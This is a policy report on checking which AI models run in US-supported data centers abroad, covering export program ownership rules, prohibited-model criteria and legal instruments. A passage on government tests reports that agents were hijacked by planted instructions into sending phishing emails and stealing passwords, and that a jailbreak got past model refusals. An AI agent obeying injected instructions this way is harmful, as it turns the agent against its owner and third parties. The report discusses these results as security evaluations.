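# Verifying that government-backed AI infrastructure runs approved American models and blocking prohibited ones

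## What the export program supports and what a check has to show

The American AI Exports Program is a US Department of Commerce program that promotes American companies' sales of complete AI systems abroad: chips, data centers, AI models and applications. The government wants other countries to adopt American AI and depend less on AI from China and other rivals. It also uses export controls, a separate body of law, to try to keep advanced American chips from being used for China's military.

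Whether a sale serves these aims depends on how the buyer uses the chips. An AI chip can run almost any model, American or Chinese, and the two look much the same from outside the data center. The government therefore needs a way to check that the data centers it supports run approved models and no prohibited ones.

### From executive order to 33 packages

President Trump created the program on July 23, 2025 with Executive Order 14320, "Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack". A technology stack is the set of layers, from hardware to finished software, that make up a working product. Commerce summarized the order that October in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Groups of companies, called consortia, jointly propose packages that cover the whole stack, and Commerce selects the ones the government will promote. Each proposal has to name target countries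 and explain, at a high level, who will build, own and operate the data centers.

The summary came with a request for information, in which Commerce asked companies and the public 28 questions about how the program should work. It received 238 comments. The two questions closest to verification were what information would show who builds, owns and operates a data center, and what conditions, beyond existing law, consortia should meet in return for federal support. Commerce did not ask how to tell which models a data center runs once it is open.

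The rules for applicants are in the International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), an April notice from the Commerce agency that promotes exports. A "pre-set" consortium is a standing team that offers a full-stack package to foreign markets without needing a named buyer. The package has to cover five layers:

1. hardware and related infrastructure, including cloud services
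2. data pipelines and labeling systems
3. AI models and systems
4. security for those models and systems
5. applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or government administration

Consortia had submitted 78 applications by the June 30 deadline, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). Commerce had intended to decide within 60 days of receiving a complete application, but it made the first designations on November 16, nearly twenty weeks after the deadline. Stan (2026) reported in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that Commerce had picked 33 groups, including one with the business software company Salesforce. Salesforce offers its own cloud architecture, a data governance product and AI agents, which run on its xGen models and on third-party models. Such a platform can add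 or swap models after Commerce has approved the package.

A second phase, with applications starting November 30, is for "on-demand" consortia, which form around a single foreign deal. By then Commerce had renamed the program the American SI Exports Program, because federal documents now use "Super Intelligence" (SI) for AI under Executive Order 14434.

### What designation brings

When Commerce designates a package, it adds it to the list that American officials show to foreign buyers. The International Trade Administration's April notice describes the benefits that may follow. Officials can introduce the consortium to foreign governments, argue for its bid and present it at program events. Export license applications linked to the package can get priority review. Commerce can also refer the consortium to the federal agencies that finance exports, whose tools include direct loans, loan guarantees,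 equity investments, political risk insurance and feasibility studies.

Designation does not guarantee a license, financing, any particular form of advocacy or a customer. The licensing and lending agencies keep their own legal standards, and Commerce can still support a competitor. Designation mostly provides a label and a better place in the queue. A data center owner cannot easily do without the license for the chips, and perhaps the loan to buy them, but those come from separate decisions.

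Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, argued that the administration should use the program for economic statecraft rather than to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. If many of the supported deals would have gone ahead without designation, the threat of losing it will not change those operators' behavior much.

Agreements between governments can carry firmer terms. On November 23, 2026, the Commerce Department (2026) announced a deal with Qatar, separate from the program, under which it will authorize the export of up to 300,000 advanced chips through 2028. Up to 100,000 are for QAI, Qatar's national AI company, and up to 200,000 are for data centers in Qatar that US companies operate. The deal has requirements for physical access, remote access and identifying customers, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce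 agency that enforces export controls, will monitor compliance on an ongoing basis. However, the announcement contains nothing about which models the chips may run.

### From chip to application

Several companies usually stand between a chip and the person who uses the AI. The chip sits in a server, typically with seven others. A data center powers and cools thousands of servers and connects them by a fast network. A cloud provider runs the software that divides the servers among customers and bills them. The provider or a customer loads a model onto the servers. An application then passes a user's question to the model and displays the answer.

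One company can do all of this, and the largest American cloud companies often do. Abroad, the roles are more likely to be split. A local firm might own the building and an investment fund the servers, while an American company operates them and a bank or ministry rents the capacity. The tenant may sublet some of it. The building's owner can read the electricity meter, the servers' owner has their serial numbers, and the operator knows which customer has which machine. Only the party that loads the model knows directly which model it is, and everyone else has to infer it or trust what that party tells them.

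Commerce itself may not know every company in the chain. Applicants explain in general terms who will build, own and operate the package, but they do not have to identify subcontractors or local partners outside the consortium unless the names are needed to calculate how much of the hardware is American.

The form of rental makes a large difference to what an operator can know. In a managed model service, the provider loads the model and keeps control of it. The customer sends requests over the internet and gets outputs back, and the provider's own records show which model answered. When a customer rents bare servers, it gets whole machines and installs its own software, including any model it likes. The provider can still measure power use, network traffic and hours of rental, but it has no ordinary view of what the machine is computing. Many customers choose bare servers for exactly this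 reason, because they do not want a cloud company to be able to read their data. (Rented virtual machines, which are slices of a server that the provider's software keeps apart, fall somewhere in between.)

The customer loads mainly a very large file of numbers, called weights or parameters, that make up the trained model. Training sets these numbers by repeatedly adjusting them over huge amounts of data. Inference is using the finished model to produce outputs. A language model produces its output one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of one. The same chips can do both training and inference.

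Whoever holds a model's weights can run it. Some American developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their strongest models secret and sell access through managed services. Other developers publish their weights, and anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have released many open-weight models. A customer in a third country can therefore run a Chinese model on American chips without buying anything from a Chinese company. The weights fit on a portable drive, and there may be no shipment, contract or payment for a regulator to notice.

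### What the April notice leaves open

The April notice does not require a data center with American government support to promise to run American models, so a supported sale may include none. A consortium must offer all five layers, but any single transaction may use only some of them. A buyer could take the chips and cloud services from a designated package, decline the American model, and load a different one. The rules are looser still for on-demand consortia, which have to cover only the layers their particular deal requires, according to the Commerce Department's program website.

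The notice normally requires American persons or companies to own and control most of the firm behind a package's model. In exceptional cases, Commerce can let a foreign "national champion" supply the models for a package in its home country.

The larger gap is that the notice sets no check on which models run after designation. Commerce applies the ownership test to a consortium's proposal, before any data center has served a customer. Applicants describe their security measures and export compliance program, but the notice requires no log of models, no report when a model changes and no access for inspectors. Commerce could add such terms elsewhere, such as in the guidance it sends to successful applicants, and it is unclear whether the conditions for on-demand consortia include any. A lender could also add them to a loan, or a licensing officer could add them to a license.

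### Two claims that need different evidence

Suppose that someone does write in such a term. It could contain either of two claims, which sound alike.

The first claim is "this compute serves American models", and examples can support it. An inspector can watch a server load an approved model, meaning one that meets the program's ownership and control rules, or send the server questions and examine the answers. The provider's billing records would also help. Each example adds some confidence. Inspectors don't need to check all the work, because the claim is only that this kind of work takes place or, in a stricter version, that it makes up most of the total.

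The second claim is "no prohibited model runs here", where a prohibited model is one that a rule, license or contract forbids on the supported compute. Examples of permitted use can't establish this, because a single prohibited model running anywhere in the data center makes the claim false. The operator has to account for all the work the chips have done, or show that they could not have run anything but permitted work. Either way, the evidence has to cover every chip for the whole period. A data center that spends 95 percent of its time on an American model and 5 percent on a prohibited one violates this claim even though it satisfies the first.

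An invented data center shows how far apart they are in practice. Call it the example site. It has 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a type that Nvidia introduced in 2022, in 1,250 servers of eight chips each. At full load the servers draw about 13 megawatts, before cooling. The site is in Malaysia and a Malaysian company owns it. That matters legally, because under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the remote access rule in force since November 19, advanced chips going to Malaysia need a license unless the recipient or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in the United States. The owner has declared that the site does one thing: it serves a single American model with 100 billion active parameters. (In many current models only some of the weights take part in producing each token, and those are the active ones.)

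Producing one token takes about two arithmetic operations per active parameter, or about 200 billion operations for this model. An H100 can perform close to a million billion operations per second at the 16-bit precision common in AI work. The fraction of that speed that chips reach in practice varies a great deal with the workload. Assuming they reach a fifth of it, each chip would produce about 1,000 tokens per second and the whole site roughly 10 million.

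If an inspector checks 100 of the 1,250 servers at random and finds the declared model on every one, that is good evidence for the first claim but weak evidence for the second. If a single server was running a prohibited model, the inspector had a 92 percent chance of missing it. If twelve servers were, about 1 percent of the site, the inspector would still miss all of them more than one time in three. Even one server is enough to be useful, because its eight chips have 640 gigabytes of memory in total, which can hold a model of around 500 billion parameters at one byte each and leave some working memory. At the speed assumed above, with the same number of active parameters, it would produce nearly 700 million tokens a day.

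Inspecting all 1,250 servers at once would show only which models were running at that moment, because an operator can replace one model with another in minutes. The chips might also be doing a different kind of work from what was declared. At 40 percent of their top speed, the same 10,000 chips could train a new model with 100 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens in about 17 days. A check therefore has to account for chip-hours, the number of chips multiplied by hours. The example site has 87.6 million chip-hours in a year. If the owner can explain 99 percent of them, the remaining 876,000 are equivalent to 100 chips running continuously all year.

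## Deciding which models are approved and which are prohibited

An inspector who finds a model on a server needs a rule for deciding whether it is allowed. The April notice has a rule for approved models, based mainly on who owns them, but none for prohibited models on chips that are already running. Whoever writes a ban into a license, loan or contract will therefore have to choose the grounds for it.

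### The ownership rule

The International Trade Administration's notice sets two requirements for the company that owns a model's intellectual property, which is usually the developer. No country of concern, and no company or citizen of one, may own or control that company "through a voting or ownership interest". US persons or companies must also own and control at least 51 percent of it. The law firm Pillsbury (2026) lists the countries of concern as Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba, Venezuela while the Maduro government is in power, and China, including Hong Kong and Macau.

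Commerce relaxes the 51 percent requirement for open-weight models. A foreign-owned one can qualify if an American company that passes both tests provides the "deployment, integration, fine-tuning, security, and support functions" needed to make it part of the package. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a finished model to a particular use.)

The relaxation does not extend to countries of concern. Whichever company runs the models, Commerce will not designate a consortium that includes open-weight models from a developer that is incorporated or has its main place of business in such a country. It also will not designate one with models from a developer in which a country of concern, its companies or its citizens hold a majority interest.

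The home-country exception applies to a foreign "National Champion Enterprise" only if the Secretary of Commerce separately finds that including the company advances the US national interest. The Secretary must first consult the Departments of Energy, State and War and the White House science office. Under the exception, a Korean developer could supply the model for a package in South Korea, but not for one in Malaysia.

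### Four cases

A closed American model is the simplest case. It qualifies if American investors own and control most of the developer and no Chinese investor has a stake. A start-up with a dozen shareholders can show this from its share register, but a company whose shares trade around the world would find it harder, and the notice has no method for counting shares held through funds. It's also unclear how large a Chinese stake can be. The clauses on other layers of the package refer to a "majority" interest, but the first requirement for model owners doesn't, so a Chinese investor with 10 percent of the shares and a board seat might disqualify the developer.

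A French open-weight model served by an American company qualifies as long as no Chinese interest owns or controls its developer. The French developer fails the 51 percent test, but the American company can stand in for it. If the Malaysian owner of the example site downloads the same weights and runs them without American help, the model no longer qualifies, because no American company is providing the required functions. Even a technical check that identifies the weights perfectly would therefore not be enough for an inspector to determine whether the model is approved.

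A Chinese open-weight model served by an American company fails because the company can make up for missing US ownership but can't change where the developer is based. The result is less clear if a developer publishes a model while based in Beijing, then moves to Singapore and sells most of its shares to investors there. The notice does not specify whether Commerce should judge the developer by its status at publication or on the day of the application.

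The hardest case is an American company that downloads a Chinese model's weights, trains them further on its own data and sells the result under its own name without releasing the new weights. The refusal of Chinese models applies only to open-weight models, and this product is closed. It also depends on who developed the model, and both companies did. Under the general rule, the American company could argue that it owns the intellectual property in the finished model, while the Chinese company may still hold rights in the base. The notice doesn't specify how much further training makes a Chinese model American.

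Chinese models may get in more easily through the application layer. The notice's only criteria for applications are the nationality and ownership of the consortium member that provides them. An American customer service product could meet these criteria even if it used a Chinese model.

The national champion exception creates another gap. Commerce can waive the whole model rule for a champion, including, if read literally, the refusal of Chinese open-weight models. A separate clause still bars Chinese companies from the consortium as members, subcontractors or local partners, but it does not cover a Chinese company that only published the weights a champion started from.

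Later checks can detect some derivative models technically, but evidence of a model's ancestry only helps if the rule makes ancestry count.

### No general list of prohibited models

The United States does not appear to have a list of AI models that private companies, or data centers abroad, may not run. The nearest thing is a Department of Homeland Security order about a single developer, DeepSeek. It told federal civilian agencies to stop buying the company's products and to remove them from their systems. The order was originally dated July 24 and was published on October 20, according to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), which quotes the Federal Register text. Agencies can request exceptions. The order does not cover their national security systems, but a law from December 2025 already restricted DeepSeek in some of those.

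The order also covers third-party products "developed using DeepSeek implementations". That goes further than the April notice on derivative models, since it would cover a product containing DeepSeek even if the product had an American brand. But the order doesn't define the phrase, so it might or might not include a model trained on DeepSeek's outputs without using its weights.

Private businesses and individuals can still use DeepSeek, according to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026). The No Adversarial AI Act would extend the federal ban to all models from foreign adversaries, but it too would apply only to federal systems. Its sponsor, John Moolenaar, was still describing what it would do "if passed" in an October press release from the House Select Committee on the CCP, *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT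 Systems* (2026).

A contract for the example site would therefore need its own definition. The developer's nationality is the easiest criterion to apply, because Chinese developers mostly publish under their own names. It is also the broadest, and would treat a small translation model from a Chinese university the same way as a model that can write cyberattacks. A model can also have developers from more than one country. The 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, is Meta's Llama with further training by DeepSeek.

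A contract could instead rely on existing government lists of companies. Exporters need a license to send American goods and technology to anyone on Commerce's Entity List. The Pentagon keeps a separate list of Chinese military companies, which mainly affects Pentagon contracts. Both lists cover organizations, not models, and neither makes it illegal to run weights that a listed company has published.

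As of June, a ban based on the Entity List would have blocked the GLM models but allowed DeepSeek, even though Chinese military buyers have asked for DeepSeek by name dozens of times. Zhipu, the Beijing company that develops GLM, is on the list, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). Commerce had not added DeepSeek by June, according to *US holds off blacklisting China's DeepSeek* (2026), a news report copied on the blog Awesome Capital.

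### Use by China's military

Much of the public evidence about those requests comes from China's military. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) publishes notices asking companies to bid for work, partly to reach suppliers outside the traditional defense industry. In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied more than 9,000 AI-related notices from January 2023 to December 2024. They picked the notices out of a larger collection with keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a language model, and then read a large subset themselves, checking the Chinese originals.

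The figure of 9,000 covers everything "AI-related", including drones, virtual reality and data management as well as language models, and the study doesn't give a count for each type. Most of the notices have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which looks more like experimentation than large-scale deployment. The collection includes no classified documents, and outsiders can't easily check it, because the notices are no longer online and the study doesn't cite them individually.

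It also ends just before DeepSeek released R1, the model that made it famous. The DeepSeek examples come from later work by two of the same researchers. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, described notices from 2025 and other recent requests:

- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui Province wanted a cyber range, a practice network for hacking and defense, that could connect to DeepSeek and other large models for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
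- In May a military laboratory requested sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling, using a DeepSeek model and one of Alibaba's Qwen models.
- In August a unit asked for a DeepSeek-based system to translate documents, analyze flight paths and compare images.
- Other notices called for DeepSeek in a command system for groups of unmanned vehicles and in tools for "psychological attack" and propaganda.

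Over about six months in 2025, dozens of Chinese military procurement documents also asked for tools based on DeepSeek, according to *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* by the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group. The procurement platform posts around 25,000 notices a day, or roughly 4.5 million in six months, so these were a tiny share of what the military was buying. That October, Reuters counted a dozen tenders naming DeepSeek and one naming Qwen, but could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen (Taipei Times, 2025).

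More recent notices name more models. Prokerala's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a news agency story about the House report, describes a May request for DeepSeek, Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and MiniMax models on a military network with no internet connection. Another notice requested DeepSeek or Qwen to help write medical records. The story also mentions a cyber range notice that uses the same two phrases as the Anhui one but is dated July 10, so the two reports may describe the same project.

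This is strong evidence that the PLA wants to use Chinese language models and is paying companies to build tools with them, but weaker evidence of what those tools have achieved. The House committees did not identify a live operation in which the military had used DeepSeek. The Jamestown Foundation cites complaints from some Chinese military researchers that DeepSeek's V3 model sometimes assigned targets too aggressively and that the trials so far had been too small.

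The notices are weaker still as evidence about the developers. Private suppliers won most of the DeepSeek contracts that Jamestown examined, and because the weights are public, a supplier can build the contracted tool without DeepSeek's help or knowledge. The House committees cited a different kind of evidence about Zhipu, reporting that people associated with a PLA cyber intelligence bureau had visited its headquarters several times, most recently in August. The committees had "moderate confidence" that the visits showed a channel between the bureau and the company, but did not say what the visitors discussed.

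A ban on any model the PLA uses would also prohibit American models such as Meta's Llama. The security company Recorded Future (2025) judged it very likely that the PLA had adapted models from Meta and OpenAI as well as Chinese ones. Reuters later reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patents and found military researchers training Chinese systems on outputs from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models (AsiaOne, *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems*, 2026). To avoid prohibiting American models, the rule would have to require more than military use, such as a contract between the developer and the military, but there is much less evidence of such contracts.

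### Results of government tests

A model could also be prohibited for failing a security test. The government already tests Chinese models at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department.

In September 2025, CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, which compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that the largest differences were in security. One set of tests involved agents, AI systems that take actions such as sending email or running programs. In a simulated environment, the testers planted malicious instructions to divert the agents from their tasks. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow these instructions as agents based on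 the leading American models. Some sent phishing emails or stole passwords.

CAISI also tried a common jailbreak, a way of wording requests to get around a model's refusals. With it, the same DeepSeek model responded to 94 percent of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. The DeepSeek models also repeated four times as many false or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models.

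These gaps are large, but the models are now old. CAISI has since tested several newer ones, focusing more on their capabilities. It found that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking was only a modest improvement on DeepSeek's V3.1, and NIST called the Kimi model "highly censored in Chinese". In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and put it about eight months behind the leading American models, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. DeepSeek's own estimate was three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations article *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

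In July CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute, tested the hacking ability of Moonshot's Kimi K3. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out one week after the model's release. On a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, ahead of 24 percent for Zhipu's GLM-5.2, which had been the strongest open-weight model in June. It never managed to take full control of a target in 41 tasks, while the best American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated break-in to a company network, Kimi K3 got through 17 of 32 steps on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Its safeguards did not stop it from trying any of this. (The testers switched off the safeguards on the closed American models, to measure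 the most those models could do.)

The gap seems to have narrowed since. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools about as well as Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview is an American model that its developer had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

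Concerns about Chinese models have therefore widened. In 2025 CAISI presented DeepSeek as inferior and easy to hijack, which is mainly a problem for its users. By late 2026 there was also concern that Chinese models were capable enough to be used in attacks on other people. A ban based on test results would have to specify which risk it addresses and how bad a result must be for a model to be prohibited. None of the published evaluations sets a pass mark.

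The ban would also need frequent updates, since a test result for one version doesn't apply to the next. Quick tests can't cover much. The Kimi K3 assessment, for example, was preliminary and based its overall cyber score on a single benchmark. A fair rule will also sometimes prohibit American models. The House report warns that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing because the weights are public, but the same is true of open-weight models in general, including American ones.

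Finally, the Commerce Department both promotes American AI exports and runs the tests, so it is not a neutral judge. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick responded to the 2025 evaluation by saying that "American AI dominates". That doesn't make CAISI's numbers wrong, but foreign buyers would have reason to want another institute to repeat the tests before they accept a ban.

### Three reasons for a ban

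People who want to keep Chinese models off American chips give several reasons, and each one calls for a different rule.

One purpose is to deny computing power to China's military. That depends on who uses the chips and what they get out of them, and very little on the model's nationality. Suppose a hospital in Kuala Lumpur rents part of the example site and runs DeepSeek to summarize patient records. Stopping the hospital would not reduce the computing power available to China's military, which already has the weights, like everyone else, and wants to run them on its own isolated networks.

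A PLA supplier could rent two of the site's 1,250 servers through a front company, giving it sixteen H100s, the number the military laboratory asked for in May 2025. If the supplier ran an American open-weight model on them, the site would have helped China's military while running only approved models. A regulator can catch this only by finding out who the customer is, which isn't easy. CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* found that close to three-quarters of 338 suppliers of AI to the PLA reported no state ownership.

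A stronger version of the argument is that the military benefits indirectly. McFaul and Bresnick point out that the PLA adopts models from China's leading commercial developers, so slowing those developers down would slow the military too. This is a good reason to stop DeepSeek or Alibaba from renting American chips to train their next models, but a much weaker reason to stop customers from running existing models. They could still help a developer by paying license fees or sending back data, but many do neither. Airbnb and DoorDash, which both use Chinese open-weight models, told the House investigators that they had never paid a Chinese model developer.

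Another reason is to protect the market share of American models. This reason is closest to the export program's stated purpose. The April notice gives more weight to packages for markets where American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and technology from a country of concern. When the hospital runs DeepSeek on Nvidia chips, American companies may sell the chips and cloud services but lose the sale of the model.

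Winning market share doesn't require a complete ban, though. A contract could require 80 percent of the example site's chip-hours to go to American models and let the owner use the remaining 17.5 million a year for others. Inspectors could check that share by sampling, whereas a total ban would require them to account for every chip. A ban could also backfire if the buyer responds by choosing Chinese hardware as well. Chinese suppliers already sell DeepSeek systems that run on Huawei chips.

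The last reason is to protect users from unsafe models. CAISI's hijacking results matter here because an agent that can be turned against its owner is dangerous wherever it runs. Several other common worries apply only to the developer's own service. The Homeland Security order cites DeepSeek's servers in China, its collection of personal data and flaws in its iPhone app, none of which affects a hospital that runs the weights on a server in Malaysia and never contacts DeepSeek. The order also warns that the models themselves may contain malware or other vulnerabilities, which would still affect the hospital.

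A ban may not be necessary even when a model poses a real danger to its users. A bank could keep a hijackable model away from its payment systems and still use it to sort documents. It is fair to ask why Washington should make that choice for a Malaysian bank. The case for a ban is stronger when failures would harm third parties, or when people have no say in which model handles their data.

### A broad ban or a narrow one

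The best argument for banning all Chinese models is that waiting to ban Chinese telecom equipment proved expensive. In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE endangered American phone networks. Some carriers, mostly small and rural ones, kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress eventually had to fund a $5 billion program to remove it. The House Homeland Security Committee argues that AI models could be worse because they are harder to trace than radios on a tower. A model can be copied, adapted and renamed until its new users have no idea where it came from.

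The House report also expects the terms for using Chinese models to get worse as dependence on them grows. Some Chinese developers now require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and Beijing has reportedly considered limiting foreign access to its most advanced models. Testing may not be enough, because a model can behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect. If so, a regulator cannot clear Chinese models one at a time and has to go by who made them. A rule based on the developer is also simple, and it applies to a new model on the day it comes out, without waiting for CAISI to evaluate it.

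I find parts of this comparison weak.

The weights of a downloaded model keep working even if its developer stops cooperating, whereas telecom equipment needs years of updates and spare parts. Beijing could withhold the next version but couldn't switch off the current one. The report's example of harm from South Korea doesn't support banning Chinese models from government-backed data centers either. In the fall, an attacker breached several of the country's banks and other financial institutions with a hacking tool that used a DeepSeek model, but the attacker could have run that model on any suitable computer.

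The argument for a narrow ban starts from the fact that American companies can legally use Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the Cursor coding tool, have used them for work such as customer support and programming. Under a broad ban, Washington would ask a Malaysian company to give up software that its American competitors can use freely.

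American alternatives to prohibited models may not be good enough yet. The House report itself finds that the United States lacks a competitive open-weight model at the price and performance customers want. A customer that needs to keep data on its own servers can't simply switch to a closed American model available only as a managed service. CAISI's 2025 evaluation found that one American model cost 35 percent less than DeepSeek's best for similar performance, but it didn't limit that comparison to open-weight models.

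A narrow ban could forbid any use of the chips by the PLA or its suppliers, and any training by Chinese developers, whichever model is involved. It could also keep Chinese models out of government systems and critical infrastructure, and forbid particular versions that fail a published test. This fits the evidence better than a ban on every Chinese model. It is also close to what the House chairmen recommended for the United States. According to Prokerala, they want federal contractors to do government work without Chinese models, and critical infrastructure operators to keep such models away from their riskiest functions. The chairmen also proposed a standard to help customers identify the model inside a renamed product. However, a narrow ban would be harder to run because the regulator would have to know the customer and the use as well as the model.

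The owner of the example site could avoid most of these problems. The site is supposed to serve a single American model, so its contract could forbid every other model, including American ones. An inspector who found a different model would not need to know who made it or what the PLA does with it. An operator that rents bare servers to hundreds of customers can't easily make the same promise, because the customers choose the models and change them often. Its contract would need to list prohibited models or developers, set a rule for derivatives, and give someone the authority to keep both up to date.

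## Choosing the legal instrument that carries the duty

A ban on certain models has no effect at the example site until a legal instrument requires someone to follow it. The United States can choose from several instruments, which bind different parties. A loan agreement binds the borrower, and an export license mainly binds the company that ships the chips. Neither automatically binds a tenant who rents a few servers two years later.

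The table compares the main candidates in early December 2026. The last is still a bill.

| Instrument | Whom it binds | What triggers it | How long it lasts after the chips arrive | What it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designation terms | Members of the consortium | An application to the export program | While the package stays on Commerce's list | Model ownership at the time of application; Commerce could add terms on use |
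| Loan covenants | The borrower, often the data center's owner | A federal loan | Until the borrower repays | Whatever the parties agree, including the model |
| Export license conditions | The license holder, plus anyone who signs an undertaking | A shipment that needs a license | As long as the condition specifies | Customer and end use; in principle the model |
| Validated end-user status | The approved data center operator | An application for approval | While the operator keeps the status | Customer and end use; in principle the model |
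| Remote access rule | Exporters, owners and operators | Knowledge that a data center will supply a large amount of compute to companies from China or another arms-embargoed country | No end date | Customer |
| May 2025 guidance | Exporters, anyone who transfers chips, and Americans who help | Knowledge that a model trained for such a company will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction | No end date | Customer and end use |
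| Remote Access Security Act | Cloud providers, including those in the US | Rules that BIS would write under the act | Depends on those rules | Mainly the customer |

### Promises in return for federal support

Designation is the weakest instrument. Commerce could require a consortium to promise to serve the approved model for as long as its package stays on the list. But the promise would bind only the consortium's members, and the Malaysian owner of the example site may be just a customer. A consortium that broke the promise would lose its designation, but the chips would stay at the site.

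A loan can carry firmer terms. The Export-Import Bank (EXIM) finances foreign purchases of American goods, and the US International Development Finance Corporation (DFC) invests in projects abroad. Loan agreements normally contain covenants, which are promises the borrower must keep until it repays the loan. A covenant could list the models the site may run and give the lender's engineers access to check. If the borrower broke it, the lender could stop paying out the loan or demand early repayment.

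A covenant in a federal loan needs no new regulation and can apply to the model directly. It also fits the aim of protecting American market share, since EXIM exists to support American exports. However, neither agency appears to have published a covenant about AI models. Owners with enough money won't need a federal loan, and one that does borrow could refinance with a local bank after two years, which would end the covenant while the chips still had years of use left. The covenant also binds only the owner, who would have to copy it into every rental contract to bind customers.

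### Conditions on the chips

An export license gives the government a stronger position, because the chips can't legally be shipped without it. BIS has the authority to restrict foreign cloud services by attaching conditions to chip licenses, but as of May it had not historically used that authority, according to Tan (2026) in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*.

BIS sometimes makes a sale depend on the buyer's conduct. Under a January rule on certain chip exports to China (Federal Register, 2026), the exporter must certify that the buyer has "demonstrated sufficient security procedures". An independent tester in the United States must also verify the chip's performance.

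BIS could use the same method for models by licensing chips for the example site only if the owner signs an undertaking to run only the declared model. The owner's signature matters because BIS issues the license to the applicant, usually the chip seller, who has no control over the data center afterwards. No public license with such a term appears to exist.

The reason for the condition would matter too, because export control law serves national security and foreign policy. A condition that bars work for China's military easily fits those purposes. One that reserves 80 percent of chip-hours for American models, so that American companies sell more of them, would probably be easier to challenge.

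Another option is validated end-user status. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) approves a data center operator in advance, and exporters can then ship to it without applying for a license each time. BIS opened the status to data centers in October 2024 with its *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization*. Applicants may have to give detailed information about their customers, and the host government has to assure the US government that the technology will be "safe and secure", as Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported. In August 2026 the regulation also required the operator, its parents and its subsidiaries to have no ties to military or military-intelligence end users, according to a copy on the website CustomsMobile.

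This status puts the duty on the company that runs the servers, which has a reason to comply as long as it wants more chips. But it's unclear how much of the August text still applies, because it included changes from an earlier regulation, the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS removed most of those changes in November.

### How the remote access rule works

Until recently, renting out a computer was not an export under American law. BIS took that position in a January 2009 advisory opinion and reaffirmed it in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company that could not buy H100s could therefore rent them in Malaysia.

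Many Chinese companies have sought access to Nvidia chips through data centers abroad. Tan reports that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their latest language models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. In December 2025, Tencent agreed to pay a Japanese cloud company $1.2 billion to use 15,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that the remote access rule came out during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company suspected of selling this kind of access to Chinese companies.

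The rule adds section 744.24 to the Export Administration Regulations, the main body of US export control rules. Some news reports describe it as treating remote access as an export. More precisely, it controls the chips that make the access possible. A company needs a license if all of the following are true:

1. It exports advanced AI chips or servers, ships them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a country.
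2. It has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that supplies compute, directly or indirectly, "to or for" certain companies.
3. Those companies, or their ultimate parents, have their headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, a list of more than 20 arms-embargoed countries that includes China.
4. The amount of compute exceeds 12 million TPP.

The data center can be anywhere outside the United States. BIS will consider license applications case by case.

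"Knowledge" has a broader meaning here than in ordinary speech. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can infer it when a company deliberately avoids the facts. The *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) states that companies may not "self-blind". Under the new rule, data centers are also expected to investigate who owns and controls their customers.

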